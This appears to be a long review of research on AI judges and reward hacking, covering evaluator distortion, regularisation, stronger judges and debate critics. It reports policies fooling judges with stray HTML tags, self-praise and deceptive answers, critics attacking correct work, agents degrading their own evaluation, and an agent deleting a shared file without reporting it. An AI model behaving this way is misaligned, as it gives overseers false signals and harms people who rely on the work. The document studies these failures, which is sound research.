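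The stronger judge helped considerably. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points on medical questions, compared with 2.26 under the weaker judge, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science questions. But the model still ended up worse than before its training, whereas Wang and Huang's theorem shows only that the agent does less well than an ideal one. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because AI models judged the quality and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training condition only once.

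The result is also evidence against preferring rubrics to overall judgements, since the same three judges noticed the decline once they gave an overall judgement instead of using the rubric. However, nobody trained a model on those overall judgements, and a model trained on them might have learned to exploit them too.

Links between dimensions complicate the theorem. Careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so an evaluator who measures only accuracy also rewards some coherence. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such links weaken the distortion but remove it only if they are perfect. Improving one dimension can also harm another. In the rubric experiment, the model wrote longer answers with more claims as training went on, and more of those claims were wrong. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that training a model to satisfy a rubric can damage an unmeasured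 quality as well as neglect it.

### More tools, more to check

Coverage may be harder to maintain for AI agents that use tools, such as a web browser, a database and a program that sends email. Wang and Huang argue that each tool adds at least one thing to check, namely whether the agent used it correctly. Pairs of tools add more, because the agent may use each tool properly but pass the wrong result from one to the other. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs interact, the number of dimensions $N$ with $T$ tools is at least

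$$N(T) \ge T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools give 55 dimensions and a hundred give 5,050. An evaluator who can afford five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. The share covered eventually falls for any $\alpha$ above zero, provided that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang think spending nearly always grows more slowly than that, because connecting a new tool costs about the same each time, while checking it against all the earlier tools costs more each time.

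The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every dimension is equally important and needs its own check. Most pairs of tools may interact rarely or trivially, and an evaluator who starts with the important ones could cover most of what the principal cares about by checking a small share of the dimensions. One test can also cover many interactions. If an agent books a trip, an evaluator who checks that the tickets exist and the dates match learns something about every tool the agent used.

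Wang and Huang also conclude that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks. Their theorem doesn't establish this, and the example of the overweighted dimension shows that an evaluation with wider coverage can distort more. They suggest testing the conclusion directly by giving the same model more and more tools and seeing whether its work gets worse on qualities that nobody evaluates.

### A conjectured threshold

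So far the agent has worked around a fixed evaluation. Wang and Huang also consider agents that make the evaluation itself worse, for instance by producing work too complicated to assess. For this case they offer conjectures with partial arguments, and say they have no proof.

They conjecture that below some level of capability an agent spends all its resources on production, and that above it the agent spends some on degrading the evaluation. They reason that an agent with few resources gains a great deal from its first efforts at the work, so it spends everything there. As its resources grow, extra work brings in less and less while the advantage of a weaker evaluation increases, until degrading the evaluation brings in more than extra work does. They also conjecture a "capability trap" just above the threshold, where a more capable agent gives the principal worse results because the damage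 to the evaluation outweighs the added ability.

Even if the basic idea is right, the sharp threshold is doubtful. It depends on assuming that the first unit of work is enormously valuable and the first unit of degradation only moderately valuable. In the effort model introduced at the start, where influence has the same square-root returns as work, the agent puts some effort into influence at every level of capability. A principal would then see a gradual change and could not count on a safe period before it began.

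Wang and Huang also assume that the evaluation's coverage does not grow as the agent becomes more capable, since more complicated outputs are harder to judge. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to confuse the evaluator. But the assumption holds only if the evaluator doesn't improve too, and recursive reward modelling tries to improve it. The conjecture is a good reason to worry about evaluators that stay fixed, but it applies less to evaluators that improve.

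### When AI does the routine part

An evaluation can also stop being informative without anyone tampering with it. In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) study contests such as hiring tests, in which an employer sees how well each candidate performs but not how they did it. Candidates can improve their performance through creative effort, such as diagnosing a fault in an unfamiliar system, or through mechanistic effort, such as writing standard code. Expertise makes creative effort more productive, and AI does the same for mechanistic effort. The employer wants creative effort, so time spent on mechanistic effort works much like influence.

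Each candidate looks for the way to reach a given performance with the least effort. When AI is weak, everyone does some creative work. Experts get more out of it, so they perform better and the employer can identify them. Once AI is strong enough, an hour of mechanistic effort adds more than even the best expert's first hour of creative work. Nobody then does any creative work, everyone needs the same effort to get a good result, and the employer can't learn anything about expertise from performance. When AI strength is between these levels, the employer can't tell the weaker candidates apart but can still identify the strongest.

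Complete collapse happens only if the first hour of creative work has a limited return. With square-root returns, the first few minutes would always be worthwhile and experts would keep a small advantage. The model also assumes that AI makes only mechanistic effort more productive. If AI also made experts' creative work more productive, performance could stay informative for longer.

Qiu and colleagues still recommend that employers use tests, but ones that depend more on diagnosis and judgement, which would separate the candidates again. That is an argument for redesigning the evaluation, probably repeatedly, because the boundary between routine and creative work moves as AI improves.

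Their evidence comes from 28 machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle between 2010 and 2021. They used a language model to count creative and mechanistic techniques in about 1,500 programs that contestants had shared. Contestants whom Kaggle ranked as experts used roughly 50% more creative techniques than the others and about the same number of mechanistic ones, and their predictions scored about 4% higher. This fits their model of contests with weak AI. However, all the competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether performance stops being informative when AI is strong. Only about 3% of entries had public code, and contestants who share their programs may differ from the rest.

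### How much influence has to move

Finding influence in a new place doesn't prove that strengthening the evaluator was useless. The old channel may have closed by more than the new one opened. The effort model can put numbers on this if the agent has a third way to spend its effort. Let $u_1$ be effort on the old channel of influence and $u_2$ effort on a new one, such as the evaluator's assistant, with weights $m_1$ and $m_2$. Keep the agent's skills and the evaluator's response to the work at 1. The agent then maximises

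$$\text{score} = \sqrt{x} + m_1\sqrt{u_1} + m_2\sqrt{u_2}$$

with $x + u_1 + u_2 = 1$. By the same reasoning as with two channels, effort divides in proportion to the squares of the weights, and the share that goes to the work is

$$x = \frac{1}{1 + m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

Before the evaluator has an assistant, $m_1 = 0.5$ and the agent puts 80% of its effort into the work. The assistant cuts $m_1$ to 0.1, and the result depends on how easily the agent can influence the assistant.

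| Case | Old channel $m_1$ | New channel $m_2$ | Effort on the work | Quality of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5 | none | 80% | 0.89 |
| Almost full removal | 0.1 | none | 99% | 0.99 |
| Partial relocation | 0.1 | 0.4 | 85% | 0.92 |
| Break-even | 0.1 | 0.49 | 80% | 0.89 |
| Net loss | 0.1 | 0.6 | 73% | 0.85 |

Setting the squares equal gives the break-even point, $m_2^2 = 0.5^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.24$, so $m_2$ is about 0.49. An assistant nearly as easy to influence as the unaided evaluator therefore cancels almost the whole benefit.

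With a new channel of 0.4, total influence falls from 20% of the agent's effort to about 15%, and the work improves. But about 94% of the remaining influence goes through the assistant, so anyone who looked only at where influence occurs would conclude that it had simply moved. To tell partial relocation from a net loss, a principal has to measure either the work itself or total influence, before and after the change.

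The table leaves out any benefit from the assistant helping the evaluator understand the work. In the last row, the share of effort on the work would return to 80% if the assistant also made the evaluator's response to the work about 22% stronger. Practice can also erase a gain, because a new channel of 0.4 reaches the break-even point once the agent becomes about 22% better at using it. A trial that is too short for agents to learn the assistant's weaknesses will therefore make the assistant look better than it is.

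A net loss can arise here only because the assistant opens a new channel of influence. If the second channel already existed and the agent can use both at once, closing the first always helps. With channels weighted 0.5 and 0.4 both open, 71% of the effort goes to the work, and cutting the first channel's weight to 0.1 raises this to 85%. About 86% of the effort that leaves the first channel goes to the work, and the rest goes to the other channel. If the agent can use only one channel at a time and both have a weight of 0.5, closing one changes nothing, because the agent switches to the other and still spends 20% of its effort on influence.

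## The case for limiting what influence can gain

The third position is to leave the evaluator roughly as it is and reduce either what an agent can gain by influencing it or how hard the agent pushes for reward. This is an option for a principal who expects agents to keep finding new ways to influence the evaluator. It is most attractive where some part of the work will always go unmeasured, as Wang and Huang's theorem assumes, because no evaluator can then block every way of influencing it.

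### Closed doors and fixed rules

In Milgrom and Roberts's 1988 model, an efficient organisation responds to influence by restricting access to its decision-makers and changing the criteria they use, and turns to financial incentives last. This is probably because a bonus for good work doesn't reduce what employees can gain through influence. If a promotion is worth £20,000 a year to an employee, the firm may need a very large bonus before an hour of work pays better than an hour spent courting the boss. If the manager won't hear the employee's case or has no power to act on it, the employee gains nothing from courting the boss, even without a bonus for good work.

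Powell notes that restricting access keeps out lobbying but can also make it harder to improve how the firm works. In his example, IBM took authority away from its personal computer division in Florida in 1984. The head of the division then regularly spent several days a week at headquarters in New York, seeking approvals and handling internal politics. A later change in reporting lines reduced the opportunity for this, but in Powell's account the change also led IBM to lose its early lead in personal computers. A milder restriction is to hide who will do the judging, so that agents don't know whom to lobby.

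Promotion by seniority is a simple case of changed criteria. When a department needs a new head, the job goes to whoever has served longest. Candidates can't lengthen their service by polishing their credentials, and the manager makes no judgement that they could sway. The rule also replaces the promise that a manager can't credibly make, since it leaves the manager no choice about who gets the job.

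In the effort model, promoting by seniority sets both $w$ and $m$ to zero for the promotion. Lowering the stakes doesn't by itself change how an agent divides its effort, so the split improves only if the agent has another reason to work, such as pride or pay for the current job. The earlier agent, which cared equally about its score and the quality of its work, put 88% of its effort into the work once its skills had grown. Halving the stakes raises that share to 94%. If an agent doesn't care about the quality of its work, the principal has to cut the weight on whatever is easiest to influence and leave the other weights unchanged.

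### Why reacting less can reveal more

A seniority rule makes no use of evidence about candidates. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study a milder rule, under which the evaluator uses the evidence but commits in advance to give it less weight than will seem best once it arrives. They prove that this commitment makes decisions more accurate.

Suppose a bank lends based on credit scores, and only some borrowers know how to raise their scores by opening and closing accounts. These differences in skill make the scores less useful, because the bank can't tell whether a high score reflects reliability or knowledge of how to raise it. If everyone gamed the score equally, the bank could subtract the same amount from each and lose nothing. The more a loan depends on the score, the more the skilled borrowers inflate it, and the less the bank can learn from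 it.

To put numbers on this, let $q$ be an applicant's true quality and $g$ the applicant's skill at gaming. If the evaluator's grade rises by $\beta$ for each extra point of score, the score is

$$s = q + \beta g$$

because applicants inflate the score more when each point is worth more. Suppose that quality and gaming skill both vary between applicants with a standard deviation of 10 points and have nothing to do with each other. The evaluator subtracts the average amount of gaming, so the average squared error of the grades is

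$$100\left[(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4\right]$$

The first term is the error from discounting real differences in quality, and the second is the error from gaming that gets through. The typical error in the table is the square root of the whole expression.

| Weight $\beta$ | Typical error of the grade | Reward for 10 points of better work | Reward for above-average gaming skill | Weight that would fit the scores best |
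|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.68 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.92 |

An evaluator who takes scores at face value does no better than one who gives everybody the average grade. If the evaluator keeps refitting the weight on scores to the latest data, it settles at 0.68, where the weight in use is also the one that fits best. Frankel and Kartik argue that this is still too high. A small cut in the weight reduces gaming immediately and barely worsens the fit, which is at its best at 0.68 and changes slowly nearby. With these numbers the best weight is about 0.59, and the gain in accuracy is small.

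The evaluator will be tempted to break the commitment. At a weight of 0.6, the scores are less distorted by gaming and would justify a weight of 0.74. If applicants expect the evaluator to raise the weight, they will game the scores more, and the weight will drift back to 0.68. Something has to bind the evaluator, such as a published formula or a contract. Competition makes this harder, since a bank that underuses credit scores is at a disadvantage against banks that use them fully. Frankel and Kartik suggest that governments might step in for that reason.

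The blunter rule also rewards good work less, since work that is ten points better raises the grade by 6.0 points instead of 6.8. This does no harm in Frankel and Kartik's model, where the applicant's quality is fixed and only accuracy counts. But suppose each applicant improves the work by one point for every 0.1 of weight. Cutting the weight from 0.68 to 0.6 then makes everyone's work 0.8 points worse but grades about 0.2 points more accurate. A bank choosing borrowers might accept that trade, but a manager who uses grades mainly to motivate people probably shouldn't.

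The result also requires applicants of the same quality to differ in gaming skill. If better applicants always find it easier to raise their scores, and applicants differ in no other way, the evaluator can work out quality from the inflated scores and gains nothing by reacting less to them. However, *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) finds that giving less weight to a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't produce it can help even if gaming doesn't fall. Applicants then compete harder on the features that do produce quality, where able applicants have the advantage.

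### Limits on a model in training

Developers of language models have used a limit of this kind for years. The Kullback–Leibler penalty, or KL penalty, reduces the reward more as the policy's answers become less like those of the model it started from. A reward model learns from the starting model's answers, so its scores are most reliable for similar answers. The penalty keeps the policy's answers similar, but it also limits what the policy can learn.

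Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restrain the policy differently. Gradient regularisation lets it move as far as it likes but steers it away from places where the reward changes steeply. The gradient measures how fast the reward would rise if training nudged the policy's parameters, and training maximises

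$$\text{average reward} - \gamma\,\lVert\text{gradient}\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the restraint. In practice, the training program computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes it again and uses the difference.

The idea is that many reward hacks sit on narrow peaks. If two answers differ only in some stray formatting, their true quality is nearly the same, so a judge that scores them far apart must be badly wrong about at least one. A policy on flatter ground produces fewer such pairs, so the judge makes fewer of these mistakes about its answers. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this under assumptions that text doesn't strictly satisfy, so the main evidence is their experiments.

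They trained Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths problems. In some runs, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters judged the answers, while in others a fixed rule compared them with the answer key. The table shows the share of test problems each trained model solved.

| Policy and source of reward | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
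| 0.5 billion parameters, AI judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, AI judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, answer key | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, answer key | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The judge was easy to exploit even though it had the correct answer. Without restraint, the smaller policy learned to raise its score by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger one lost almost all its maths ability.

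Ackermann and colleagues also trained the smaller policy without regularisation, using stronger judges of three and four billion parameters. Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and regularisation gave about the same accuracy and took 84 minutes, compared with 88 for the four-billion judge. In this experiment, a principal could have either used a stronger judge or restrained the policy, with much the same result.

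Neither restraint made up for the lack of a correct reward. The smaller policy reached 41.0% with the judge and regularisation, but 52.1% with the answer key and no restraint. The KL penalty, a blunt restraint, helped the smaller policy a little when the judge was easy to fool but lowered its score by about eight points when the reward was sound. Gradient regularisation helped in both cases, so a restraint doesn't always hurt performance when the reward is sound.

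The comparison between gradient regularisation and the KL penalty is less reliable, because Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either one for the maths runs. When they tuned both on a general instruction-following task, gradient regularisation had a smaller advantage. The largest policy they tried beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularisation and 52.8% with the KL penalty. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the same trade-off between strengthening the judge and restraining the policy may not hold for large ones.

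Regularisation also has a gap. If a judge favours every long, confident answer, small changes to such an answer barely affect its score, so the policy can exploit the judge even where the score is flat. Ackermann and colleagues saw no case of this, but they warn that regularisation could make such exploitation worse. Regularisation is probably a better defence against isolated errors, such as the HTML tags, than against the general preference for persuasive answers that Wen and colleagues found in people.

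### How widely cheating varies

Outside the laboratory, models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan began publishing test results for AI agents in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the highest, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

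Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

The estimates are rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking of the best few models is unreliable. But errors of that size can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Differences between companies don't fully explain it either, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

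Because every model faced the same tests, the gap must come from the models. Skill at influence and the opportunity to use it don't fully determine how much an agent cheats, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to change how hard agents push. But we can't tell from the rates what made the difference. A developer might have restrained the policy during training, used better judges, penalised cheating directly or removed tasks with loopholes, and the first two belong to rival positions in this dispute. The tests also check for acts such as tampering, so a model with a low rate could still write wrong answers that people find convincing.

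### What blunt rules give up

The obvious objection is that a good evaluator knows things no rule can capture. A manager may know that the longest-serving engineer is very good with machines but bad with people. Milgrom and Roberts similarly argue that the less certain the future is, the more likely a rigid contract is to produce a bad decision. There is also evidence that firms whose management practices look rigid and inefficient tend to perform worse.

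Powell replies that this correlation may be misleading, because firms choose rigid rules where decisions are complex and influence does the most damage, and those firms would have struggled anyway. With flexible practices, they might have done worse. This is plausible, but it lets a defender of bureaucracy explain away almost any badly run firm. A fair test requires assigning the rules at random.

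Corgnet and colleagues tested such a limit in their laboratory firms by assigning some to discretionary pay and others to equal pay. When employees had no way to inflate their figures, firms with discretionary pay produced $2.28 more per ten-minute period. When employees could inflate them, firms with equal pay produced more, at $17.64 compared with $16.25 under discretionary pay.

The reversal is statistically significant, but the $1.39 lead for equal pay isn't. About a third of the swing came from equal-pay firms producing more when employees could inflate their figures than when they couldn't, an unexpected result that looks like chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that influence erodes the value of a manager's discretion, but weaker evidence that the fixed rule is better after that happens.

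A principal can also keep much of what the evaluator knows by giving its scores partial weight instead of ignoring them, as a seniority rule does. In the numerical example, ignoring the scores gives a typical error of 10 points, while a weight of 0.6 gives 5.4. But partial weighting protects less as agents become better at influence. If the differences in gaming skill double, the best weight falls from 0.59 to 0.42, and the typical error rises to 6.8 even at that weight. To get back to 5.4, the principal needs scores that are harder to game.

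## Whether stronger AI judges are fooled less

Scores are harder to game when the judge makes fewer mistakes, so one way to fix an AI judge that is easily fooled is to use a more capable one. How long this works depends on whether the policy's influence over the judge is limited by the judge's own ability or by its lead over the policy. If the limit is the judge's own ability, the fix can last, since a judge that can follow every line of a proof will reject a broken one no matter who wrote it. If the limit is the judge's lead, next year's policy will fool a judge that resists this year's, and developers must keep improving the judge to maintain the same resistance.

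Developers may not be able to rely on judges that are much more capable than the models they judge. Kenton and colleagues think it would be natural for developers to use one generation of model to judge the next, and the new model can then become more capable than its judge during training. Judges may also improve with each generation, but that assumes skill at judging rises along with skill at the work, which needs separate evidence.

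### Larger judges and small policies

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), Haosen Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems. The reward came from a frozen AI judge that saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. Wang used eight judges, all but one with at least as many parameters as the policy. For each pairing, he set a pass mark that 80% of right answers cleared at the start of training, then tracked the share of wrong answers that cleared it.

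The table shows what happened to the smaller policy, which solved 33% of unseen problems before this training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
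| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The 7-billion Qwen judge was the hardest to fool. Late in training it accepted 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 54% of the larger one's, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. Even so, its false acceptances had more than doubled. One solution it accepted correctly found that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

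Under the best judge, which had 7 billion parameters, both policies ended about where they began, while the weakest judges ruined them. Average accuracy never rose by more than about four percentage points in any pairing. When Wang instead rewarded the larger policy for matching the answer key, it gained 5.4 points, so the judges had held it back. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from the answer key, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the judges isn't good evidence against them.

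To compare the two explanations, Wang measured a judge's ability, $A$, as the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. He measured its lead by comparing $A$ with the share of problems the policy solves, $c$:

$$\text{lead} = \ln\frac{A}{1-A} - \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The 3-billion Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and the share of wrong answers it rejected had halved after about 26 steps. The 7-billion judge had a lead of only 1.49 over the larger policy, but its share took about 90 steps to halve. These results, like those from a second pair of runs, are evidence against the idea that the lead protects a judge.

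Across all 12 pairings, a judge's ability was also a better predictor than its lead of how badly it ended up being fooled (correlations of −0.69 and −0.30 respectively), but the difference could be chance. With only two policies, the experiment can hardly separate the explanations, because the lead is the judge's ability on another scale minus one of two constants. The lead is also calculated from the policy's accuracy at maths, not its skill at writing convincing wrong answers, which is what threatens a judge. The one judge smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so Wang never tested a judge that was clearly weaker than its policy.

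A judge's size is only a rough guide to its ability. Within each model family the larger judge was fooled less, but three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from different makers ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong answers.

### Which errors a policy finds

A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still be easy to exploit, because a few errors are enough if training finds them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which errors these would be. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. With $N$ answers per training step, a trick that makes up a share $r$ of the answers and succeeds with probability $f$ earns this many rewards per step:

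$$\text{exposure} = N \times r \times f$$

Suppose there are 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about one. The policy will probably learn the first trick sooner, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge when used.

Lyu and colleagues planted 14 tricks in a small policy by fine-tuning it on examples, then trained it against seven judges in 36 runs, including three controls with no planted tricks. The policy came to exploit a trick in 12 runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Two of the judges were closely related. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate of the two (97.9% against 93.3% on ordinary answers)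 in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

The planting matters for interpreting these results, because without it the policy produced such tricks in only 19 of about 175,000 answers and exploited none of them in the control runs. Haosen Wang's policies needed no planting, presumably because a weak policy already writes fluent wrong solutions. A judge's most dangerous error may therefore be to accept the kind of mistake the policy already makes often.

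In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick with a fixed rule, as a developer might after noticing it. In all four, the policy switched to another trick against the same judge, though the researchers had planted many alternatives, which made switching easy.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. GRPO, the training method these studies share, rescales the rewards of the answers it compares. If the judge accepts only one answer out of eight, that answer gets a score of about 2.5, but if it accepts seven, each of them gets about 0.35. On a hard problem, a trick that fools the judge is often the only answer accepted, so training reinforces it strongly. Training therefore rewards influencing the judge most where genuine work seldom succeeds, and a judge that isn't fooled on easy tasks may be fooled once developers move to harder ones.

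A judge with a known bias can be exploited even when it is much larger than the model it scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a 4-billion-parameter policy a 27-billion-parameter judge and added a bonus for one feature irrelevant to quality, such as praising one's own answer. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. This took 68 to 478 training steps, and fewer when the feature tended to appear in good answers anyway, because ordinary learning then made it more common. With the bonus for self-praise, the policy's score on a health benchmark fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any bonus raised it to 47.4.

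The experiment shows that a much smaller policy can find a bias in a 27-billion-parameter judge. Because the researchers added these biases themselves, it can't show how many biases such a judge has of its own.

### When an even stronger judge is fooled

Haosen Wang could count false acceptances because the maths problems had known answers. Open-ended requests have no such answers, so researchers often use a stronger judge to check whether a policy has really improved. Liu, Yu and colleagues did this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to rate a large set of answers, then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to judge from those ratings. They used these smaller judges to train policies, and gpt-oss-120b to grade the results.

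Among judges that gave a score without reasoning first, larger ones let their policies reach a higher peak and delayed the reward hacking described earlier, but did not prevent it. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first received rising ratings from gpt-oss-120b, a stronger judge. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that a policy with 8 billion parameters had earned its high ratings with deceptive answers that misled both gpt-oss-120b and the judge used in training. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to guard against the deception, but this did not work.

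The same policy beat a reference model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. It scored higher than Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. A developer who trusted either judge would have mistaken the deception for a major advance.

The probable cause is a weakness that several judges share. The reasoning judges had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained judges to reason without this imitation, policies fooled the judge that trained them but no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b. For the 4-billion-parameter judges, agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers was almost the same either way, at 85.9 and 85.1, where 100 is perfect. So imitation may have passed on the stronger judge's mistakes along with its skill.

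These results also weaken the case for relying only on a more capable judge, or one further ahead of the policy in ability. The stronger judge had many times the policy's parameters and took no part in its training, yet the policy had learned to influence it by training against a much smaller judge with similar tendencies.

Judges trained to think at length, using nearly 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per verdict, did produce policies that the stronger judge rated higher than those from judges that used about 40. But once deceptive answers can get high ratings from the stronger judge, those ratings can't show whether the extra reasoning made the policies better or only better at deceiving. Finding out would require readers or hidden answers.

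### A critic for a weaker judge

Developers can also keep the same judge and give it a critic, as in the debates described earlier. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first hopeful result from training debaters, after an earlier attempt had found no significant gain. The debaters argued for assigned answers in a two-choice reading test, which is quite different from producing their own work.

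Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic protects the training reward itself. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems alone. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the debate runs, that model acted as both author and critic of its solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The author's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

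Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stability than on the two-point gain, because a developer who doesn't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

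Without a critic, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the author's reasoning. Nearly every solution eventually contained text written as if it came from the judge or an opponent. With a critic, the judge kept checking solutions step by step, and its verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

Kenton and colleagues concede that their 99.9% probability for the difference in peak accuracy is too high, because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also had only three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and a single run on true answers. Debate also took longer to train.

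In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without training any models. They sampled up to 20 solutions to each coding problem and kept the one the judge rated highest. Choosing from more solutions raised the judge's ratings but lowered accuracy. A round of criticism removed this effect, and letting the author reply raised accuracy further. They used only ten problems, so this is supporting evidence at most.

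A critic seems to make up for some weakness in the judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it faster. But when the author could also reply to the critic, accuracy came close to what the ordinary judge reached with a single critique. The faster exploitation doesn't help to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of its lead over the policy, since weakening a judge reduces both.

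A critic can only do so much for a judge that doesn't understand it. In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well when trained only to do that. It could recognise the right answer but struggled to convey it to the judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

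In tests that involved no training, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* also found that debate improved on having one AI argue unopposed only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues cite a further condition from the same researchers' work, that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right from wrong. If both findings hold up, a judge could fall behind the author without losing control, as long as it stayed above that level and the critic stayed ahead of it.

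### Whether the critic is a new channel of influence

In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. It had learned to exploit the judge's bias towards length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models will normally end this way unless something restrains the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words solved the problem, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. So the best result for a strengthened judge depended partly on a blunt limit of the kind the third position recommends.

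In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write and criticise solutions to maths problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. In a version where the critic spoke twice and had the last word, it learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it first agreed that the solution was correct, then reversed itself in its final turn. The judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it began rejecting correct solutions. With a stronger judge, the 30-billion-parameter model itself, accuracy fell more slowly and by less.

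Yet the solutions kept getting more accurate. Under the weaker judge, their final accuracy was between the levels reached by training without a critic and by training on true answers.

The earlier measure of what an author gains by being right can explain this. Suppose the judge alone accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, and the critic talks it out of a share $k$ of its acceptances regardless of merit. The gain from turning a wrong answer into a right one falls from $t - f$ to

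$$(1-k)(t-f)$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.5$, the gain is 0.40 without the critic and 0.20 if the critic overturns half of the acceptances. In the effort model, $w$ and $m$ shrink by the same factor, as they do when a principal lowers the stakes, so the author has no reason to change how it divides its effort. If the critic overturns 95% of the acceptances, the gain is only 0.02, and random variation in the verdicts may hide it. Selective attacks can make the gain negative. If the critic overturns 60% of the acceptances of right answers but only 20% of the acceptances of wrong ones, $t$ falls to 0.36 and $f$ to 0.40, so the author earns more by being wrong.

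So this is relocation, since influence has moved from the author's solution to the critic's attack. A developer who will use only the solutions can tolerate a critic that is equally unfair to all of them, but one who also needs reliable verdicts or honest critiques can't. Using a single model as both author and critic may do further harm, because the training that improves its solutions also rewards it for attacking correct work. Neither study tested whether this behavior carries over to other tasks.

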